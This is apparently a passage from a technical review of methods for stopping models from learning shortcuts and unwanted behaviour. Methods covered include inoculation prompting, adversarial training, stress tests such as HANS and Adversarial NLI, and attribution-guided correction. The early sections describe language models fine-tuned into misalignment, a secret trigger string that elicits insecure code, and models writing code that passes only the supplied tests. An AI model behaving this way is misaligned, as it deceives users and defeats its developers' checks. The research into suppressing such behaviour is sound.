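| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o trained with 90% insecure code, the template turned about a quarter of the answers from acceptable to misaligned. A developer who tested only plain questions would have concluded that the helpful conversations had solved the problem.

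A model trained with inoculation prompting can rely on a feature of the instruction other than its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which some answers matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the format of those examples. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never claimed to be Hitler when asked without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also often brought the persona back, so the models seem to have relied partly on the wording. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts restored it, so the problem depends heavily on which instruction is used.

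*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) argues that the evidence for inoculation is complicated because training with any fixed prompt can tie what the model learns to that prompt. Both wanted and unwanted behaviour may then fade simply because the later prompt is different. Varying the wording of the instruction brought back the wanted behaviour, but also some of the unwanted behaviour. Grant and colleagues' results suggest that a changed prompt is only part of the explanation. When they trained with neutral or random prompts and then removed them, the model kept at least 95% of its evil score. But most of the evil behaviour that remained after inoculation disappeared when they tested with a different system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation.

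Adapters avoid some of this problem because the developer removes the condition. In three tasks, Riché and colleagues tried prompts that negated the inoculation instruction, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the same subject. These prompts brought back unwanted behaviour after inoculation prompting, but not after training with the basic adapter. The gated adapters were less reliable. An automated search for other prompts found none that made models trained with the basic adapter worse than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this result weak evidence. Users could still get the unwanted behaviour by asking for it directly.

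Another remedy changes the training examples. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, set aside the clean examples, the 5% that showed only the wanted behaviour. They repeated these until they made up 25% of the training data, paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted behaviour, and inoculated the rest. In all six tests, this produced less unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts than ordinary inoculation did, and on average it kept more of the wanted behaviour. The problem became substantially worse when examples with unwanted behaviour slipped into the clean set, while inoculating clean examples by mistake had little effect.

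### Knowing what to suppress

Each method requires the developer to identify the unwanted behaviour in some form before the final training run.

| Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that makes the starting model show the behaviour |
| The version by Dymkiewicz and colleagues | The same, and a small set of examples known to be free of the behaviour |
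| Preventative steering | Replies that show the behaviour and replies that show its opposite |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Someone who can recognise the unwanted concept among the model's internal directions |
| Inoculation adapters | A dataset that shows the behaviour without the wanted one |

The instruction may have to describe the misbehaviour precisely. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that inoculation works best in this kind of fine-tuning when the instruction names the specific misbehaviour, such as writing code that passes only the supplied test. This assumes the developer knows how the model will cheat.

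A developer can sometimes weaken a model's reliance on a feature by describing that feature only in general terms. Tan and colleagues trained a model on secure and insecure code, with a secret string of characters in every prompt that led to insecure code. An instruction that the assistant was malicious only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" greatly weakened the string's effect without identifying the string. Instructions that mentioned no trigger worked much less well, so the developer still had to suspect that a hidden trigger existed.

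Developers may not be able to tell from the training data what the instruction should describe. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models too gave some broadly misaligned answers. The instruction about a malicious assistant reduced this misalignment, but a developer reading the training examples would have had little reason to think of malice.

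## Adversarial testing and training on the failures it finds

The fine-tuning methods above work only if the developer can describe the unwanted behaviour in advance. Adversarial testing searches for inputs on which a model fails, so it can also uncover problems the developer did not expect. The developer can then train on the failures and search again. To find failures, a computer can look for tiny input changes that alter the output, a developer can build a stress test for a suspected shortcut, and people can write examples to defeat the current model.

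### Tiny changes that alter the answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly to make a model answer wrongly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether such changes exploit flaws in a model's weights or real patterns in the data. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They usually limited each change to a length of 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a photograph, a change of that length would alter each value by less than 1% of its range.

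They define a feature as a function f that gives each image a number. In a task where the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive after each image is changed in the worst allowed way. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs, they built a new training set:

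1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
3. Compute a small change that makes the classifier answer "cat".
4. Save the altered photograph with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
5. Repeat this for every photograph, train a new classifier on the results, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

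One version of the experiment used randomly chosen target classes. The other followed a fixed rule, so that all images of dogs, for instance, received the same wrong label. A repeat of the experiment used Restricted ImageNet, which has nine groups of animals.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
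| Altered, target class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. A classifier that had learned from what people can see in these photographs would call every dog a cat and fail the test. But the new classifier was right on 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing would give 10%. It must have learned something from the tiny changes that also identifies real cats. If the changes had exploited only quirks in the first classifier's weights, the new one could not have learned anything useful from them. This is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples features rather than bugs.

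They do not claim that this explains every adversarial example, and they cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that does not use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, so these features may not be meaningless to people.

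### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training makes the search for such changes part of the training procedure. Instead of the average loss on the original images, it minimises the average of the worst losses that small changes can cause:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · [max ℓ(θ; x₁ + δ₁, y₁) + … + max ℓ(θ; xₙ + δₙ, yₙ)]

Each maximum covers all changes δ up to a size limit ε. Ilyas and colleagues followed the procedure of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They altered each image in seven steps that raised the loss, keeping the total change within ε, and then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

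An invented example shows how this affects the features a model learns. Each input has one strong number, which equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has 100 faint numbers, each averaging 0.2 in the label's direction, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. An adversary may change each number by up to 0.4.

| Feature | Average of y · f | Average after the worst change | Accuracy | Accuracy after the worst change |
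|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong number | 0.8 | 0.4 | 90% | 90% |
| The mean of the faint numbers | 0.2 | −0.2 | 97.7% | 2.3% |

Ordinary training produces a model that relies mainly on the faint numbers, because together they predict the label better than the strong number does. Under adversarial training, any weight on the faint numbers raises the worst-case loss, so the model relies on the strong number instead. This lowers its ordinary accuracy by nearly eight points, and more data would not recover them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that such a trade-off exists in a simple setting. In a variation on that example, *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) calculates 94.4% accuracy for the best ordinary classifier and 88.0% for a robust one. Not every task has this trade-off. Ilyas and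 colleagues describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only adversarial training finds it.

They also built a training set that contains mainly robust features. For each original photograph, they recorded the numbers that an adversarially trained network computes just before its last layer. They took another photograph at random, adjusted its pixels until the network computed nearly the same numbers for it, and gave it the original photograph's label. The features this network uses still predict the label in these images, but anything left over from the random photograph does not. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

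| Training | No change | Worst change up to 0.25 | Worst change up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy by about 4.4 points. The third row shows that much of the weakness comes from the data, since ordinary training produced a far more robust classifier when the images contained mostly robust features. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues more generally that discouraging shortcuts often reduces accuracy on data like the training set.

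Adversarial training can weaken a model's reliance on features that nobody has named, because the developer specifies only how much an input may change. For the same reason, it does little about shortcuts that changes of that size could not erase, such as a hospital tag or the lake behind a bird. An adversarially trained model may still rely on either.

### A stress test for word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a stress test for language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples supported this shortcut and only 261 contradicted it.

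Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for only half of them. Two narrower versions of the shortcut apply when the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first (a subsequence) or a complete grammatical unit of it (a constituent). The table gives results for BERT, which scored 84% on ordinary MultiNLI test pairs.

| Shortcut | Example in which it fails | BERT, shortcut right | BERT, shortcut wrong |
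|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would score 50% in every cell. The difficulty of the sentences does not explain the pattern, because people recruited online scored 75% when the answer was "yes" and 77% when it was "no". BERT did not always follow the shortcut, however. When the shortcut was wrong, BERT was right on 39% of one type of sentence with "and", but on none of the pairs that only swapped subject and object. The test is therefore good evidence that BERT relied on word overlap, but it also shows that its basis included something else.

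More recent fine-tuned models can fail in the same way. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the baseline models answered "yes" to 94.7% of HANS pairs. "No" is correct for half of the pairs, so the models got at most 10.6% of that half right. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the text made the models answer "no" to about 87% of pairs, so they stopped following the shortcut without learning to judge the sentences correctly. Recent papers still use HANS as a test, including *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), which applies it to Llama-2, and *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026).

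### Training on the stress test

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, enlarging it by about 8%. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS and did not fall on ordinary pairs. To see whether BERT had learned more than the templates, they retrained it with some templates withheld and tested it on those.

| Withheld type of sentence pair | Correct answer | BERT before | BERT after training on other types |
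|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | no | 0% | 100% |
| Relative clause on the subject | no | 1% | 93% |
| Passive, roles reversed | no | 0% | 0% |
| Passive, roles kept | yes | 100% | 0% |

Training on failures helped BERT with some sentences it had not seen, but it also created a new error. When the training data included passives whose answer was "no" but none whose answer was "yes", BERT answered "no" to all the passives whose answer was "yes". McCoy and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to answer "no" whenever the first sentence is passive.

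On a separate set of comparisons between animals, where the right answer was "no", the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### People writing against the current model

People can also look for failures without deciding in advance which shortcut to test. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to do this in three rounds:

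1. A writer receives a passage and a target answer, which says whether the new sentence should follow from the passage, contradict it or do neither.
2. The writer invents a sentence with that answer and sees what the current model predicts. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to a limit.
3. Other people check the sentences that defeated the model.
4. The researchers train a stronger model on the new examples and start another round. They set aside some of the confirmed failures as a test set.

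Confirmed failures made up 18.3% of the examples in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The third round used a wider range of texts, and the rate for Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.9%. The average time to find a confirmed failure rose from 199 seconds in the first round to 355 in the second.

These figures show that the models became harder to defeat, but not whether training on one set of failures prevents the next. BERT's scores are useful here because after the first round the writers worked against a different model, RoBERTa. Guessing would score 33%.

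| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

The zero is by design because the first test set contains only examples that BERT had got wrong. Adding the second round's data raised the second test score by 12.6 points but the third by only 4.1. Adding the third round's data then raised the third score by 12.7 points. The model therefore improved mostly on the kind of failure that people had already found.

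Some of it may also come from new shortcuts. RoBERTa, trained on all the data, scored 48.9% and 44.4% on the last two tests. A version that saw only the invented sentence and never the passage scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how difficult the tests are, but it also means these scores are little evidence that RoBERTa used the passage. The new data also did not weaken every known shortcut. On a separate stress test for word overlap, RoBERTa scored 67.9% without the adversarial rounds and 67.4% with them, although its score for numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6%.

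*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public platform. Over two to four rounds per task, people's examples produced confirmed model errors 33% of the time in language inference, 34% in question answering, 35% in sentiment and 44% in hate speech. These rates are not comparable between tasks because the models and instructions differed. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), which covers the hate speech project, reports that models trained on later rounds were harder to trick and did better on an independent set of tests. *Dynabench* warns that a model may lose what it learned earlier as writers concentrate on its latest weakness, and recommends testing it on all previous rounds.

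### Whether more rounds keep helping

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had three groups write sentences for a language inference task over 20 rounds. One group tried to defeat a model that the researchers updated after every round, another tried to defeat a fixed model, and the third worked without a model. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round about the same ten passages. The test consisted of nearly 1,000 sentences that experts wrote without trying to defeat any model.

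For the first four rounds, the examples written without a model gave the best results. The updated model later overtook the others, and after 20 rounds it made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on non-adversarial examples. Its training examples were also more varied. This is good evidence that many rounds can improve performance beyond adversarial tests. However, the training and test sentences were about the same ten passages, so the result doesn't show that the benefit extends to new texts.

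These experiments used much weaker models than those of 2026. Researchers still test small language models on the second round of Adversarial NLI, as in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026). It is uncertain how much the largest current models would gain from further rounds of this kind.

### What a passed test shows

The earlier limit of about 1% on reliance, from 300 films whose output never changed, applies equally to failures, provided that the developer draws the tests independently from the inputs the model will meet in use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

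1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

For n tests without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a model fails on every film with a certain tag and on no others, and one film in 1,000 at the hospital where it was tested has the tag. A random sample of 300 films from that hospital has a 74% chance of including none with the tag. If another hospital puts the tag on 40% of its films, the model will fail on 40% of them, even though the developer's calculation was correct for the first hospital.

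The tests also have to be independent. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, but BERT often got nearly all the pairs from one template right or nearly all of them wrong. As a test of how a model handles new sentence types, HANS is therefore closer to 30 tests than to 30,000, and 30 tests without a failure give an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate. Even that limit assumes that the researchers chose the templates at random, which they did not.

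Adversarial searches also do not draw inputs at random, so it is encouraging if skilled people cannot defeat a model, but this does not show how often the model will fail in ordinary use. A developer who has trained on the failures needs new tests, since BERT's perfect score on HANS did not carry over to all the withheld templates. The result applies only to the model tested, because models that differ only in their random seed can behave differently on stress tests.

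### Features that the tests never separate

Passing a test does not show which feature a model relies on if the candidate features agree on every test input, as shape, size and location did in the stars-and-moons task. Adding more tests of the same kind does not help, no matter how many. Similarly, on HANS after the extra training, a BERT that identified who did what to whom and a BERT that had memorised the 30 templates would both have scored 100%. Only the withheld templates could distinguish the two, and the results on those were mixed.

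A developer who has a list of features and can set each one freely needs only a few inputs to separate every pair. Five inputs allow 32 different patterns of "present" and "absent", so each of 20 features can have its own pattern, and if the model follows just one feature, its answers show which. This does not work if the model combines several features, or follows an unlisted feature that shares a pattern with a listed one. People writing adversarial examples, or programs that synthesise inputs, may separate the unlisted feature from the listed one by accident, but when the model passes, the developer cannot tell whether they have.

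## Correction cycles guided by feature attribution

A developer who can't separate two features by testing can use an attribution method to score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For an image, these scores form a heatmap, which may highlight something irrelevant.

### A horse classifier that used a tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier. Both recognised horses accurately. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives each pixel a score so that the scores add up to the model's output. The neural network's highest scores were on the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's were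 often in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

They confirmed this by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's "horse" score but hardly changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Examples like these show that the model used the tag, but not how often the tag decided the answer.

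People can't inspect thousands of heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also had a computer group similar ones. The heatmaps for the horse pictures fell into four groups. One highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the last two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* repeats this analysis with tools that other researchers can use.

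Grouping also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when looking through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object. The network needed square images, so the software padded the borders, and on aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. The network used the padding to recognise aeroplanes, and a different kind of padding strongly changed its output.

### The correction cycle

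Finding a shortcut is the first half of a cycle:

1. Train a model.
2. Compute attributions for some of its predictions.
3. Ask someone who knows the subject whether the highlighted parts are good reasons for the prediction.
4. Correct the data or the loss.
5. Retrain the model and check its attributions again.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, call this explanatory interactive learning. They distinguish three outcomes for each example:

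| Prediction | Explanation | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Nothing |
| Wrong | Treated as wrong | Supplies the correct label |
| Right | Wrong | Marks the parts that should not matter |

Ordinary testing would count the last case as a success. The developer can correct the model by adding counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the marked part randomised and the label unchanged, or by penalising it for responding to that part.

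Schramowski and colleagues compared counterexamples with the penalty on small pictures of clothing with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade matched the label in training and was random in the test. Accuracy was 48% without correction, 82% with one counterexample per training image, and 85% with three or five. The penalty also gave 85%. A computer simulated the person in this test and marked every error perfectly.

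### Penalising the input gradient

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the penalty, which uses the input gradient, one of the simplest attribution methods. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel's value changes slightly. If slightly brightening the tag on a knee radiograph would sharply raise the arthritis score, the tag's pixels have large gradients. A computer can calculate the gradients for all pixels with about as much computation as one prediction, so it can recalculate them throughout training.

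The loss has three parts:

L = Σₙ −log pₙ + λ₁ · Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · g_nd)² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first part is the usual prediction error, where pₙ is the probability the model gives to the right label for image n. The second part is a penalty in which A_nd is 1 if a person has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and g_nd is the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all the labels with respect to that pixel. The third part is an ordinary penalty on large weights. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

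Suppose the tag is a single pixel that the developer has marked, and the model gives the right label, "arthritis", a probability p of 0.9. If the pixel has a weight of 1.5 in the model's score, then with two labels

g = (1 − 2p) × 1.5 = −0.8 × 1.5 = −1.2

Its square is 1.44, so with λ₁ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.144. Suppose training reduces the tag's weight to 0.3 and increases the joint's weight enough to keep p at 0.9.

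| Weight on the tag | Prediction error | Penalty on the tag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.105 | 0.144 | 0.249 |
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.006 | 0.111 |

Both rows have the same prediction error, so ordinary training would not favor the second, but training with the penalty would.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction error are about equal in size. Held-out accuracy is a poor way to choose λ₁ because the held-out data may contain the same shortcut.

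They also tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner, similar to the clothing pictures. A network trained on digits without squares classified 96% of test images correctly. A network trained with the squares reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in a test where the squares' shades were random. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level for digits without squares.

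### Diseased sugar beet leaves

Schramowski and colleagues applied the cycle to 2,410 images of sugar beet leaf discs, some healthy and some infected with a fungus. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient gel. One network received ordinary colour images and another hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light. The hyperspectral network was 99% accurate, which seemed too good for such a hard task.

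Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer. The hyperspectral network's heatmaps highlighted the leaf for healthy discs but the agar for infected discs, even when the infected leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under healthy and infected discs reflected light differently.

A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained both networks with the gradient penalty, applied at the last convolutional layer. They also tested the hyperspectral networks on images with the background replaced. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected discs. Guessing would give 50%.

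| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, original background | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the correction worked. The new heatmaps also highlighted the leaf, but the researchers had chosen the strength of the penalty by looking at heatmaps, so this isn't an independent check. The corrected network still lost 8 and 13 points when the background changed. It may still have relied partly on the agar, or the artificial backgrounds may have disturbed it in another way.

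For the colour network, no penalty strength between 0.1 and 1,000 gave acceptable heatmaps in every training run. Schramowski and colleagues explain that the most useful information about the leaf lies at wavelengths that a colour image doesn't capture. A penalty can discourage a shortcut, but the network also needs a core feature to learn instead.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (*Interpretations are Useful*, 2019) worked with 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, of which 2,282 showed cancer. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did. A network trained in the ordinary way used the patches as a sign that a lesion was benign.

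Their penalty uses contextual decomposition instead of gradients. This method follows an image through the network and splits the final score into the part that comes from a chosen region and the rest. If the score for "benign" is 4 and the method assigns 3 of it to the patch, the penalty pushes that 3 towards zero. The calculation includes the combined effect of pixels within the region, whereas a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to each pixel.

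The table gives results for test images without patches. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most cancers and most of its cancer predictions are correct.

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all images | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, images with patches left out | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

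The new penalty gave the best results, but leaving out the images with patches achieved more than half of the gain in F1. The gradient penalty may have done so badly partly because it needs a lot of memory, which meant Rieger and colleagues had to train with small batches and could not try many settings.

The collection had no images of a cancer with a patch beside it, so the test set had none either. A network that still used the patch could miss the cancer in such an image, but this experiment can't show how often that would happen.

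The two penalties also differed on coloured digits, where each digit had its own colour in training and the test reversed the colours. Ordinary training and the gradient penalty both gave 0.2% accuracy, and the contextual decomposition penalty gave 31.0%. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a person can't mark the colour without also marking the shape. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contribution of single pixels, which can carry colour but not shape. Both penalties gave at least 97% on digits with a grey square in the corner, where a person can easily mark the square.

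### A project on COVID-19 radiographs

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) documents a project that went through the cycle several times. A team of computer scientists, information systems researchers and hospital physicians trained a network to sort chest radiographs into normal, viral pneumonia and COVID-19. They started with a public collection that many other researchers had used.

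| Round | What the team changed | Accuracy | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First model, ordinary training | 91.06% | The network used a letter R on the film as a sign of COVID-19 |
| 2 | Penalty outside the marked parts of the body | 94.50% | The network responded to signs of the patient's age |
| 3a | Children only, no COVID-19 cases | 93.91% | Images of the same patient might be in both training and test data |
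| 3b | New normal and pneumonia images | 67.23% | The network had trouble telling COVID-19 from other pneumonia |

The R marks the patient's right side but does not appear on every film. The team suggested that some hospitals or machines include it more often than others. They hired online workers to outline the torso, lungs and throat in nearly 3,000 images, then penalised the network for responding to anything outside these areas.

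The second model was more accurate, and its heatmaps seemed to show typical patterns of disease in the lungs. But the physicians noticed that some heatmaps also highlighted the shoulders, where a growing child's bones differ from an adult's. The team checked the sources and found that every normal and viral pneumonia image came from a child, while most of the COVID-19 patients were adults. The network could therefore identify many COVID-19 cases by recognising that the patient was an adult.

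In round 3b, the team took normal and pneumonia images from another large collection. Accuracy fell to 67.23%, and the network often mistook COVID-19 for other pneumonia in images from a separate hospital. The team stopped the cycle to reconsider its data. The COVID-19 images still came from a different source than the rest, so shortcuts may have raised even this lower figure somewhat.

The project is good evidence that people can use attributions to find serious faults in a dataset. It is weaker evidence that the penalty worked, because Pfeuffer and colleagues do not report testing how much the second model still relied on the R by erasing it or adding it to other films. The share of COVID-19 cases the network recognised fell from 96% to 89% after the penalty. We would expect this drop if the network relied less on the R, but other effects of retraining could also have caused it.

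### Changing the attribution without changing the reliance

A penalty on attributions can lower a marked region's scores without changing how much the model relies on that region. Suppose a tag's brightness is 0 when the tag is absent and 1 when it is present. A network adds nothing to its arthritis score when the brightness is below 0.4 and adds 3 points when it is above 0.6, with a steep rise in between.

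| Brightness of the tag | Points added | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tag) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1 (tag) | 3 | 0 |

No training image has a brightness of 0.5, so the gradient penalty is zero for every image. Pasting the tag onto a film still adds 3 points. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a small change, but the developer wants to know the effect of removing the whole tag.

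In *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured how closely changes in attributions matched changes in reliance. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a background type that matched the label, or a tint over the whole image. They then trained networks with several methods that all used the outline of the clothing.

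Two methods penalised attributions outside the outline or pushed the heatmap towards the outline's shape. They raised the agreement between heatmap and outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer predicted the label. A third method, which also trained the network on the clothing alone with everything else masked, raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

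Reliance was measured as the networks' accuracy on images that contained only the clothing minus their accuracy on images that contained only the shortcut. Training on masked images increased both this difference and accuracy. The training worked best for the corner square and for backgrounds that closely matched the label, and less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing.

The images were small and artificial, and the researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on test images without a predictive shortcut. A developer may not have such test images, so the gains could be smaller in practice. The comparison still suggests that a developer who has outlined the core feature should first use the outlines to edit the training images. It also fits Dembinsky and colleagues' description of an earlier study by Viviano and colleagues, in which better-placed attributions did not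 necessarily improve accuracy on new kinds of data.

The evidence for the horse classifier has a similar gap. Schramowski and colleagues trained a network on five kinds of picture from the same collection, and its heatmaps highlighted the tag. After they retrained it with the gradient penalty, the heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, and accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. But the penalty trains a network to have small gradients at the tag, so a gradient heatmap is a poor test of whether the network still uses it. A better test would be to cut and paste the tag, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

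Developers can also compare different attribution methods. LIME hides parts of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. LIME could detect the tag in the example above because it would remove the tag completely. But it can miss features that gradients find. Ross and colleagues trained a network on a table that combined measurements of flowers and tumours. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements, so the network used them. Gradients gave these measurements high scores, while LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement.

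Heatmaps can also be unstable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows, for a simplified network, that a small change in the input can greatly change the heatmap when the gradient varies rapidly between inputs. In its experiments, adversarial training made heatmaps sparser and more stable under random noise but could make them less stable in other respects. Smoothing the network's internal maps during training recovered much of the lost stability. A developer should therefore check that a heatmap stays similar when the image changes slightly before asking anyone to judge it.

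### What annotators can recognise

The cycle also depends on who judges the attributions. In the COVID-19 project, anyone could see that a letter R was irrelevant, but only the physicians recognised the shoulder bones of a growing child. The online workers could not have excluded these bones by outlining the body more carefully, because the shoulders are part of the torso.

Marking everything outside the core feature, as the teams did with the leaves and the radiographs, covers shortcuts nobody has thought of, if they lie outside the feature's outline. It doesn't cover a tint, the patient's age or the image quality, which can affect the pixels inside the outline.

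Automatic marking has similar limits. Rieger and colleagues used a program to find the patches by looking for regions whose colour differed from typical white skin. The corrected network's heatmaps seemed to give lower scores to patches whose colour was far from that skin tone, perhaps because the network could identify them more easily.

People may judge simple explanations well when they already know the right answer. Schramowski and colleagues told 106 participants the rule for sorting images of nine black or white squares, then showed them a model that became more accurate over time. Trust that the model had learned the rule grew among participants who saw no explanations and among those whose explanations highlighted the correct squares, but it did not increase significantly among those whose explanations came to reflect a wrong rule. A doctor looking at a radiograph has a much harder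 task, and blind tests are needed to find out whether attributions reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects.

### Moving the model to another rule

Even if a penalty removes one shortcut, the model may adopt another, as in the Whac-A-Mole effect when developers change training data. Ross and colleagues demonstrated this with images that were 5 × 5 grids of coloured squares. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle squares in the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every image, and the network always learned the one about corners.

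When the researchers penalised the network for using the corners, it switched to the top row. They had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, although 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. With weaker penalties, the network used a mixture of both rules. The penalty gave the researchers a lot of control, but it worked without any information about which rule was correct, so if the corners had been the core feature, it would have moved the network to the shortcut.

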